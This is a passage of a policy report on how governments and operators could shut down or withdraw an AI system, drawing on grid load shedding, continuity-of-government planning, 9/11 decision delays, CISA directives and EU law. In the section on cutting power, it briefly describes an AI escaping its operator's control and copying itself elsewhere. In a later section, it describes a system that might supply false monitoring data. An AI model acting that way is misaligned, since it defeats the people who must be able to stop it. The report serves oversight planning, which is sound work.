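Texas passed SB 6 in 2025, partly because data centres were asking for enormous amounts of power. The law covers customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment or arrangements that allow the utility to cut their power when it is already shedding ordinary customers. Critical gas facilities and some critical industrial sites are exempt. In an energy emergency, the grid operator can also direct large customers with suitable backup generators to use them or reduce demand.

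SB 6, sometimes called a kill-switch law, allows large loads to be disconnected when electricity is short. It gives nobody the authority to judge what an AI system is doing. A bitcoin mine and a hospital's AI provider both count as large loads unless someone has obtained an exemption. The law also settles some practical matters that are hard to settle during an emergency, such as who must install the switch and when the utility may use it.

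Some companies are making similar arrangements voluntarily. Geman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that OpenAI has promised to cut demand at a planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, when the grid is strained. The cut could reach a gigawatt, roughly what 700,000 homes use. OpenAI wants to do the same at future campuses and says it will agree with utilities on how much it can cut, how quickly and for how long. A permitting bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states require such cuts as a condition of grid service.

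The industry used to resist this. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that about a year earlier another large company was still defending the "five nines", the idea that data centres must be available 99.999% of the time, or all but about five minutes a year. Many tasks can wait longer than that, and training a model can usually pause for an evening, but a stroke patient can't wait for the grid to recover. The agreements with utilities will set how much electricity a campus gives up, but the company will presumably choose which computing jobs to stop, and in what order. An ambulance service would be wise to have its place in that order written into its contract.

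### Cutting the power to stop an AI system

In an October 2026 white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its grid power quickly.

One obstacle is identifying which of many possible buildings is running the system. Another is backup power, which kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events. It is also unclear which officials may order a disconnection and which institutions would have to carry it out. Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, with the grid "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that electricity law was not written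 for an industrial site that must be disconnected urgently because its activities could harm people thousands of miles away. A court order might arrive after the system had copied itself elsewhere.

The white paper concentrates on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. In a disaster that threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and cutting the power would probably fail if the system could move faster than people could find it. The finding therefore doesn't show that a government would be helpless in every case, and it concerns only the United States. It also doesn't apply directly to the ambulance region, which knows where its system runs and is willing to stop it. The region can do that in seconds by revoking a password, while cutting power to a data centre would be slow and would also shut down unrelated systems.

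Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The grid rules cover both. FirstEnergy got a description of who could give the order, a number of megawatts to cut, and a ten-minute deadline. A law that names an official who may order an AI system stopped but requires no working switch would leave that official in a similar position to FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who could have ordered cuts but had no plan for making them fast enough.

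### How far the comparison holds

Load shedding works largely because of its trigger, low grid frequency. Anyone with a suitable meter can measure the frequency, and meters across Texas will show almost the same number, so an operator doesn't have to persuade a sceptical utility that it has fallen from 60 hertz to 59.3. Low frequency is also a direct physical effect of the shortage that the cuts are meant to fix.

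Evidence about an AI system is usually much weaker than a falling grid frequency. It may be a few odd outputs, a worrying test result or an engineer's theory about what the fault could do next. The logs may belong to a supplier with a commercial interest in what they show. In the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe was below 2% even after a fairly accurate alarm went off. Colgan and colleagues warn that milder measures can fail if people don't agree quickly enough that a system is out of control, and that the system might supply false monitoring data. A broken meter can give a misleading frequency reading, but the grid can't falsify one.

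Ohio in 2003 was closer to the AI case than Texas in 2021, because the frequency looked normal, the alarms were silent, and companies disagreed about how much one line could carry. NERC responded partly by requiring better monitoring, but it didn't wait for a perfect signal before requiring FirstEnergy to be able to act. Likewise, while its engineers are still debating which warning signs should trigger a full shutdown, the ambulance region could train enough dispatchers to take over bed assignment within, say, ten minutes.

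It also makes sense to pre-authorize small, reversible steps on simple evidence, because mistakes do less harm. A relay that trips by mistake leaves some people without power for a while, whereas a mistaken full shutdown of the dispatch system would kill about 200 people in the earlier example. If staff phone the wards and find five free beds that the system lists as full, the duty manager can take bed assignment away from it without asking anyone. A fear that the system will corrupt drug doses nationwide is much harder to quantify. An order based on that fear probably needs a person with wider authority and at least some discussion, even if that delays the order.

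Load shedding also differs from the dispatch system's shutdown in that it can benefit the same people it harms. A family that loses power for half an hour would also have lost it in a total collapse, probably for longer. If the utility rotates the cuts properly, almost everyone accepts a small loss to avoid a much larger one. The dispatch system's shutdown puts the region's residents at risk mainly for the sake of patients elsewhere, so the fairness of load shedding is a poor argument for imposing that risk, though there may be other good arguments for doing so.

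Partial cuts also work differently for an AI system than for a grid. Dropping 10% of a grid's demand can keep the power on for the other 90% because everyone draws on the same limited supply. Taking an AI system away from 10% of its users doesn't protect the rest from a fault unless the fault comes from overload or spreads from one user to another. If the dispatch system is corrupting shared hospital records, disconnecting one quiet district won't protect the others.

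Another rule for grid operators does seem to transfer well. They must run the grid so that it can survive losing its most important line or generator, and after such a loss they have 30 minutes to make it able to survive the next one. By that standard, the ambulance region was in violation from the day it let its dispatchers go. A regulator could apply a similar rule to embedded systems by asking every month whether the service would keep working if its most important AI system stopped that evening.

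Load shedding may be most useful to the region after the switch-off, when dispatchers are short of capacity. Suppose they normally receive 100 calls an hour and can handle only 60 by hand. The number of people waiting is then almost as clear a signal as grid frequency, and everyone in the room can see it. The region could agree in advance that when ten callers have waited more than two minutes, the duty manager may postpone routine transfers between hospitals and, if the queue keeps growing, send callers with minor injuries to a nurse's telephone line. Dispatchers can do this more precisely than a power company because they can ask each caller what is wrong, whereas a utility that cuts a circuit cuts power to ventilators and televisions alike.

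## Continuity-of-government planning: who decides when the usual decider cannot

Load shedding works partly because a grid always has an operator on shift who may order it. The ambulance region also has a duty manager at all hours. But suppose only the head of the health authority may switch off the whole dispatch system, and she is on a ten-hour flight when engineers find the first corrupted drug record. Unless someone else has the authority to decide, the system will keep running until she lands. The US government has prepared for a more extreme version of this problem since the early Cold War, when a nuclear attack could have killed the president and most of the cabinet within an hour.

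The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the rules that federal agencies follow to keep working through a disaster. The current rules seem to be in FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), although the national policy above it has been changing. President Biden issued a new National Continuity Policy in January 2025, which the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) cites. Two months later, President Trump's order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* called for a review of all such policies within 180 days. The directive binds only federal bodies, but FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) offers planning advice to any organization, which would include an ambulance service.

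### The parts of a continuity plan

An agency starts by listing its *essential functions*, the work it can't put off even during a disaster. It makes one senior official accountable for each function, maps the staff, equipment, data and sites that the function needs, and looks for single points of failure. For an AI withdrawal, this list would identify what has to keep running afterwards. The region's essential function is getting ambulances to patients, not running the dispatch software. If the plan treated the software as the function, staff would try to restore it as fast as possible, which is the wrong goal when somebody has just switched it off on purpose. The directive requires agencies to be able to keep essential functions going for at least 30 days, or until normal operations resume. In the earlier example, the region needed 120 days to approve a replacement, so a fallback that lasted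 only 30 days would run out three months too soon.

An *order of succession* is a ranked list of posts, not named people, that determines who may order the withdrawal if the head of the authority can't be reached. FEMA requires at least three successor posts for each leader, preferably including one in a different part of the country. The list must also state when a successor may take over. Otherwise, a deputy could spend the first twenty minutes trying to reach her boss.

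A successor takes over a whole post, whereas a *delegation of authority* gives someone a particular power. The delegation has to be in writing and state what the official may do, any exceptions, when the power starts and ends, and whether the official may pass it on. The region could use one to set out what the duty manager may do on her own authority. For example, she might be allowed to cut the system's access to hospital records after two independent alarms, but not to shut the system down. FEMA requires yearly training on such limits. Without it, she might forget during a night shift that she has the power.

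*Devolution* moves both the authority and the work to a different team at a distant site. Since that team is already in place, the switch can be almost immediate. If the region's own control room can't cope without the AI, a neighbouring region's dispatchers might take the ambulance calls, provided they don't depend on the same model. A devolution plan needs "active" triggers, where a leader decides to start it, and "passive" ones, where the leaders are out of reach and staff act once certain criteria are met. A passive trigger is a form of pre-authorization, and the region could write one for switching off its AI.

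*Exercises* show whether these arrangements work. Agencies must rehearse their most critical functions every year and other essential ones every two years, test their emergency call lists every month, and record what went wrong. An exercise for an AI withdrawal should mainly measure how long an order takes to reach someone who can carry it out. The region could phone the second person on its succession list on a Sunday night and time how long it takes for a technician to revoke the password on a test copy of the system.

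### Eisenhower's advance permission

President Eisenhower had to decide how far to delegate the use of nuclear weapons, because a surprise attack might leave commanders no time to ask him or no working line to reach him. In the mid-1950s he approved the use of these weapons in advance for air defence, and he later approved broader instructions for a handful of top commanders. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that the broader instructions applied only if US territory or major US forces were under serious attack, so a border skirmish wasn't enough. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or whoever had taken his place.

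A commander's freedom to act depended on the target. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles at the United States, without consulting anyone. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the country or its forces abroad, a commander first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as he could without losing his command. If the attack was only on forces overseas, he could strike the attackers but not the Soviet Union itself. Eisenhower and his successors were willing to delegate more where a mistake was less likely to start an all-out war.

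Eisenhower went over the drafts himself because he worried that someone might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also didn't want these commanders to pass the authority to subordinates without his approval. The President and the Bomb describes a February 1957 draft that limited the number and size of the weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

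The still partly secret instructions to the Atlantic commander, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, contain a riskier rule. The commander had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and try them all. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. Silence therefore counted as evidence of an attack. That may have been reasonable when an attack was the most likely reason for every line to fail at once, but a technical problem could have had the same effect. A duty manager who can't reach the head of the health authority knows only that her boss isn't answering, so her passive trigger should also require separate evidence of the fault in the AI system.

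Burr also points out that a US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack was overwhelming his troops. The political scientist Peter Roman has asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control and accepted more danger. Part of the answer is that Eisenhower trusted his commanders and thought Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. The attack that the authority was meant for never came, so the fact that nobody used it is weak evidence that it was safe.

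### The shoot-down order of September 11, 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, only the president or the secretary of defense could order an airliner shot down. Air traffic officials who wanted military help with a hijacking needed several levels of approval, and the procedure was designed on the assumption that there would be time to get them. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reconstructed what happened after hijackers took over United Airlines Flight 93.

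| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:34 | Word of the hijacking reaches FAA headquarters |
| 9:36 | Controllers in Cleveland ask whether anyone has requested fighters, and hear that officials far above them must decide |
| 10:03 | The plane crashes in Pennsylvania after passengers fight back |
| 10:07 | The military's air defence centre for the northeast first learns of the hijacking |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney authorizes fighters to engage the plane, unaware that it has crashed |
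| 10:31 | The shoot-down order reaches the air defence centre |

If the passengers had not fought back, the plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, so the order came at least eight minutes too late. The centre's commander didn't pass it on, because he was unsure of its ramifications. The pilots the centre had sent to Washington had instructions only to identify aircraft. At 10:39, Cheney incorrectly told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the order had reached the pilots.

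Cheney decided within seconds, according to an aide. The delay came in getting the information to him and getting his order to people who knew what to do with it. FAA headquarters never asked the military for help with Flight 93, and the FAA missed the first 48 minutes of the Pentagon's emergency conference call. A longer list of successors would have done little to solve either problem.

The opposite danger arose within the same hour. At about 10:30, officials in the White House shelter heard that another hijacked plane was only a few miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to shoot down what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Secret Service agents had also asked an Air National Guard general for fighters, outside the military chain of command and without the knowledge of the president or vice president. From 10:42 the general's pilots took off "weapons free", which left the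 decision to shoot to the lead pilot, while other pilots over Washington had no permission to shoot.

Less drastic orders went much better. At 9:25, the FAA's command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42, the centre's national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever done this before, and about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident. Sliney's order resembles an AI withdrawal more closely than the shoot-down does, since it took a huge service out of use at once. It went well largely because the fallback was to land the planes, which pilots and controllers did every day. If he had been wrong, the main harm would have been many delays. An order to switch off the region's dispatch system would be much harder to give, because there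 is no fallback that staff practise daily and a mistake could do worse than cause delays.

### How many people should hold the power

Giving more people the power to act makes it less likely that all of them are out of reach, but more likely that one of them uses it by mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 0.5% chance of an emergency that kills 50,000 people unless the region shuts its system down within an hour. Each official with the power to order a shutdown is out of reach 10% of the time. There is also one false alarm a year, and each official has a 1% chance of responding to it with a full shutdown, which kills 200 people.

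| Who can order a shutdown | Expected deaths a year because no order comes | Expected deaths a year from mistaken orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Either of two | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Any one of five | about 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Two who must both agree | 47.5 | about 0 | 47.5 |
| Any two of five | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Adding a second official helps a great deal, but each one after the third causes more deaths by mistake than they prevent. Requiring two signatures when only two people can sign is the worst arrangement, because nobody can issue the order if either is asleep. Letting any two of five people decide is by far the best, at least with these figures.

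That result depends on the officials being independent, and in practice they often won't be. A failed phone network would put all five out of reach together. A convincing false alarm might also fool all of them. On September 11, the FAA wrongly reported that American Airlines Flight 11, which had already hit the World Trade Center, was still flying towards Washington. On a Pentagon conference call, the air defence command "confirmed" this, but it was only repeating what the FAA had told it. If a false alarm always convinced either all five officials or none of them, expected deaths from mistaken orders under the two-of-five rule would rise from 0.2 to 2. Letting any one of the five act alone would then be about as safe, because a second signature would no longer catch any mistakes. A second signature would be more useful if the second official had to check the wards by phone instead of reading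 the same screen.

### Consents from several institutions

US law requires far more agreement before the government takes over a large, failing financial company. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Treasury Secretary put such a company into receivership, in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes control and winds it down. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section, the Secretary normally first needs a written recommendation backed by two-thirds of the serving members of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's. With every seat filled, that is at least five governors and four directors. The Secretary must also consult the president. The rules differ for some companies, such as brokers.

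The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests how quickly officials can collect such consents. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Sunday, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had announced protection for all its deposits, including those above the insured limit of $250,000. They used a 1991 exception rather than the Dodd-Frank power, but it requires similar consents from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and then the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024). Officials took the same steps for Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. The FDIC estimates that the guarantees cost it $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

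Officials needed these votes to spend a great deal of money on limiting the damage from Silicon Valley Bank's closure, but not to close the bank. The region could similarly let one official stop the dispatch system while a larger group approves an emergency contract for dispatchers from elsewhere.

Two days is fast for a decision involving three institutions and a president, but it would have been too slow for Flight 93. The weekend also helped officials because banks do little business then, whereas strokes can happen on any day. Even a duty to consult, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, can take more time than an emergency allows.

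A quick partial restriction can provide some of that time. Suppose the chance of the drug-dose catastrophe is 3% over 60 days, spread evenly. Two days of discussion with the system running normally would then result in about 50 expected deaths from the catastrophe. If the duty manager restricted the system first, and this cut the risk by 80%, the same discussion would result in about 10. The region could therefore let her restrict the system alone and require several consents for a full shutdown, although the restriction would also do some harm to people who depend on the system.

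### Living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires the largest banks to submit *resolution plans*, often called "living wills", for closing them quickly and in an orderly way if they fail. A plan covers the operations that other people depend on, how the bank's parts rely on each other, and what would keep payments and computer systems running during the closure. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC both find a plan not credible, the bank must fix it or face stricter limits. In December 2016, the two agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring nonbank subsidiaries until it had corrected its plan.

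The same idea could work for an embedded AI system. Before buying the dispatch system, the region would have had to show how it would run ambulances without it. The plan would need to list everything that exchanges data with the system, the order in which to disconnect those links, the dispatchers who would take over, and the help the supplier must give during the changeover. With yearly updates to the plan, a regulator would have noticed in the second year that most of the dispatchers had gone. That would have been a good time to object, because rehiring them would still have been fairly easy and nobody had yet died because of the false bed list.

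Officials may not follow a living will. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over instead of carrying out its resolution plans. They may have been right, and the planning could still have been useful. But an ambulance region probably won't find another company able to take over its service in a weekend.

### Preparing for a loss of control

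Planning for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system is at a much earlier stage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks also differ on how staff should escalate a warning, and governments and companies have no common framework for analysing these risks.

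Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write down who escalates what to whom, rehearse the procedure regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They want governments to work with developers on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, consider making companies report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also want developers, government departments and AI safety institutes to coordinate more closely across sectors and borders.

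The missing thresholds are probably the most serious gap. A deputy with clear legal power to shut a system down still needs to know what should make her use it. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that agreeing on a number is difficult even with decades of accident data. A region could start with simpler triggers, such as a count of false bed entries, but setting one would be harder for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

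The advice to developers is also harder to apply to embedded systems, because a supplier can rehearse its own escalation perfectly and still not know how many ambulance services would lose their dispatcher. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control is impossible from those where it is merely "extremely costly". The ambulance region's case is closer to the second kind, so it matters a lot whether the people whom regaining control would harm take part in the planning. RAND has also run exercises for the top of government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during an AI crisis.

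Duty managers and suppliers' engineers need that sort of practice too, preferably together. On September 11, Pentagon operators had trouble finding secure phone numbers for the FAA. As an easy first step, the region and its supplier could exchange the numbers of people who can act at night, and call them every month.

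## Emergency powers that governments already hold

The ambulance region can switch off its own dispatch system. If its managers refuse, or if forty other regions use the same model and find the same fault, the national government may want to step in. It would need a legal power to do so, and would have to look for one in laws written for wars, bombs, hackers, sanctions and failing banks.

### Closing communications networks

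The oldest US power of this kind is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Closing wire facilities requires a war or a threat of one, and that power ends six months after the war or threat does. The president must judge either step necessary for national security or defence, but need not consider the effect on people who rely on the network.

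The president doesn't have to ask Congress first, as the title of JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) indicates. Congress can end the wire power early by a resolution of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision on similar arrangements makes it doubtful that this would bind the president. President Roosevelt invoked the radio power in an order three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and President Truman revoked the order in 1947. No president seems to have closed anything under section 706 since.

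Some people read the section as a kill switch for the internet, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*, and a bipartisan group of senators has proposed amending it. It is uncertain whether the section covers a data centre that runs an AI model. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental" to sending signals by cable. The government could argue that this includes a computer answering requests over a network, and the supplier would reply that its business is computing, not communication. Even if the government won, a company that disobeyed would normally face a fine of at most $5,000, though the possibility of a year in prison might do more to deter its managers.

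*Standard Operating Procedure 303*, or SOP 303, is narrower. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted it in March 2006 for shutting down mobile networks in a crisis, mainly to prevent people from setting off bombs by phone. Under the process described in a 2007 government review, state homeland security advisers or DHS officials decide on a shutdown, which can cover one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine, asks a set of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the phone companies. A similar process restores service once the centre decides the shutdown is no longer needed.

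A shutdown would also stop people nearby from calling an ambulance on their mobile phones, possibly just after a bomb had gone off. It isn't publicly known whether the centre's questions cover emergency calls. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked DHS for the procedure in 2012, after officials cut mobile service at a San Francisco train station during a protest. EPIC's president, Marc Rotenberg, said the secret policy "threatens public safety", according to FOIA Advisor.

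EPIC sued, and in 2013 a district judge ordered DHS to release the document. The appeals court reversed the order in 2015, holding that the government may withhold law enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life, without having to identify whose, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and DHS released parts of the document in July 2016, according to EPIC's *Internet Kill Switch*.

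DHS had a reasonable argument for some secrecy. It feared that someone who knew how the centre verified a request could impersonate an official and trigger or prevent a shutdown. That is a reason to hide the passwords and call-back numbers, but a much weaker reason to hide who may order a shutdown and what they must consider first. A government that wrote a similar procedure for AI systems could publish those rules, since hospitals need to know what would trigger a shutdown in order to prepare for one.

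There is no confirmed use of SOP 303. Reports that DHS had used it after the Boston Marathon bombing were false, according to VICE's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*.

### Orders to the government's own agencies

The US government has much more practice at switching off its own software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, can issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat seriously endangers a federal agency's information security. Civilian agencies must comply, even for systems that contractors run for them. Defense Department and intelligence agency systems are exempt, as are other national security systems.

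In December 2020, CISA learned that attackers, later identified as Russian intelligence, were exploiting SolarWinds Orion, which many agencies used to monitor their networks. CISA's *ED 21-01*, issued on a Sunday, told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and to confirm this by noon on Monday. It was only the fifth emergency directive CISA had issued, according to Defense One (2020). Agencies with the right expertise first had to copy the machines' memory to preserve evidence for investigators. The ambulance region would want to copy its dispatch system's memory before shutting it down, since nobody yet knows why the system lists empty beds as full.

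CISA gave three reasons for the order: attackers were already exploiting a widely used product, they were likely to get into agency systems, and the damage would be grave. It didn't mention the drawbacks of disconnecting Orion, although agencies would lose a tool for watching their networks while intruders might be inside them. The statute does require CISA to use the least intrusive means possible and to keep directives in force for the shortest time practicable. CISA described disconnection as the only remedy known at the time, which probably satisfied the first requirement.

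CISA took longer to settle the conditions for restarting Orion. Even after SolarWinds offered a repair, agencies had to wait for CISA's permission to reinstall the software. In January 2021, CISA let agencies rebuild it if an investigation had shown that the attackers had gone no further than initial contact. If there was evidence that they had gone further, the machines had to stay disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA. At this stage CISA also told agencies to weigh the remaining risk against Orion's usefulness. The directive formally stayed open until January 2026, when CISA closed it along with nine others (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*).

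On January 19, 2024, CISA first told agencies to take protective steps against flaws in two Ivanti products that control access to networks. After some attackers found ways around those steps, CISA issued *Supplemental Direction V1* on January 31, which gave agencies until the end of February 2 to disconnect every copy. To reconnect a copy, an agency had to reset it to factory settings, rebuild it with a supported version, and replace the passwords, keys and certificates it might have exposed.

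CISA still sets deadlines of a few days. In October 2026, it gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). A similar order could require agencies to disconnect a hacked AI system. It would be hard to justify such an order against a system that sends patients to the wrong hospital because of an internal fault, since that isn't obviously a threat to information security. CISA also can't use this power to give orders to private hospitals or local ambulance services.

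A separate rule covers federal agencies' own use of AI. An April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to qualify, including emergency services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and trained human oversight. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, short pilot programmes that meet certain conditions.

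The trigger is a failure to follow the practices, which doesn't always mean the system is dangerous. An agency could have to switch off a useful system because nobody had finished its impact assessment. To avoid this, the agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver every year. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process goes back to the Biden administration.

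The waiver allows the harm from removing an AI system to count in the decision, but it can also favor agencies that neglect their fallback. If the ambulance service belonged to a federal agency, letting its dispatchers go would make it easier to show that switching off the AI would impede critical operations, which would strengthen the agency's case for a waiver. OMB could reduce this problem by granting a second year only to agencies that had used the first to build a fallback.

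DHS has since gone further with a new AI directive, in effect since September 2026, that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly recertification should still apply to high-impact uses.

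### Sanctions and production orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the US president act directly against a supplier, but only if there is a foreign connection. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and may then block dealings in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and successive presidents have often renewed emergencies for decades. The Act does not require the president to weigh the effect on people who depend on the blocked product.

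The government can still choose to take account of people's dependence on a product. In June 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales after a month but could keep sending updates until September 29, which gave customers about 100 days to find a replacement. Commerce could not switch off the copies already on people's computers. This was close to the orderly removal in the earlier calculation, and the fixed date stopped customers from putting off the change forever.

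The Kaspersky approach would suit a foreign-made AI system that the government distrusts, but not an American model that works badly in American hospitals. Congress has also barred the use of IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and in 2020 judges blocked an attempt to ban TikTok partly for that reason. An AI supplier might argue that its model's answers are information too. Export-control law, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, is a separate power.

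The *Defense Production Act* of 1950 mainly lets the president make companies produce things. The president can require a company to accept government contracts and fulfil them before others when this promotes the national defence, which the Act defines to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2020, the government used it to make General Motors build ventilators. The Act also lets the president allocate scarce resources, so in theory the government could take computing capacity away from a civilian service, but scarcity is not the reason to withdraw a service that produces a false bed list.

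It might be more useful after a shutdown. In the earlier example, most of the deaths came during the wait for a replacement. If the region spent part of that wait in a supplier's queue, an order putting it first could save lives, though the order might delay another customer with an equally urgent need.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives authorities the most direct powers over AI, but it uses "withdrawal" differently from this report. In the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market, while "recall" includes disabling one that customers already use. An order to stop the region's dispatch system would therefore be a recall.

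Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities hold this power over AI systems. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself. It can also require action on a high-risk system that follows all the rules but is still dangerous, which OMB's rule doesn't clearly provide for. EU product law requires these measures to be proportionate, so an authority could consider the deaths a recall would cause, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to consider continuity of service.

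The EU AI Act lists ambulance dispatch systems as high-risk. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for most high-risk systems on the list were due to apply from August 2026, but a new regulation has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, an authority has few high-risk rules to enforce against a dispatch system. Systems in service before the deadline are also partly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2025). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only give the EU more time.

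Mills also points out that an organization that uses someone else's AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. If the region built its dispatch system on a general-purpose model, it could legally be the provider, and the recall order would then go to the region. The company that made the model could keep selling it to the other forty.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, may separately request that a supplier restrict, withdraw or recall a *general-purpose model*, such as those behind chatbots, where "necessary and appropriate". A supplier that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules on these models became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission doesn't seem to have ordered a withdrawal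 yet. It may struggle to gather the evidence for one, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The Act can also shorten the wait for a replacement. For exceptional reasons such as protecting life, an authority may allow a high-risk system into service for a limited time before it passes its formal assessment. A region that had just lost its dispatch system would have a good case for this permission, provided someone checked the new system's bed list against the wards.

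### Making a bank suspend its supplier

European financial supervisors must explicitly consider the consequences of removing a technology supplier. Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers suppliers that many banks and other financial firms depend on. According to the National Law Review, the EU's financial supervisory authorities designate these suppliers as critical based on their importance to the financial system, the functions they support and how easily firms could replace them. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included several large cloud companies.

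One of the European authorities oversees each critical supplier and can recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to agree or to explain why it won't. National supervisors then tell the banks about the risk. If a bank doesn't deal with it adequately, its supervisor warns that a decision may follow within another 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can make the bank suspend all or part of the service until the supplier has addressed the risk, or end the contract. It must take into account the type and size of the remaining risk and the seriousness of the supplier's failure, with regard to:

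- how grave the failure is and how long it has lasted
- whether it has revealed serious weaknesses in the supplier's procedures or controls
- whether it made a financial crime possible
- whether it was intentional or negligent
- whether suspension would endanger the continuity of the bank's business, despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption
- the opinion of the supplier's cybersecurity regulator, where the supervisor has asked for one

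The fifth factor is close to C₀, the cost of immediate removal. But it counts disruption to the bank's business, so a supervisor might not give separate weight to customers who can't pay their rent that week. Supervisors must also give banks enough time to carry out the exit plans that DORA requires, which are like living wills but cover leaving a supplier.

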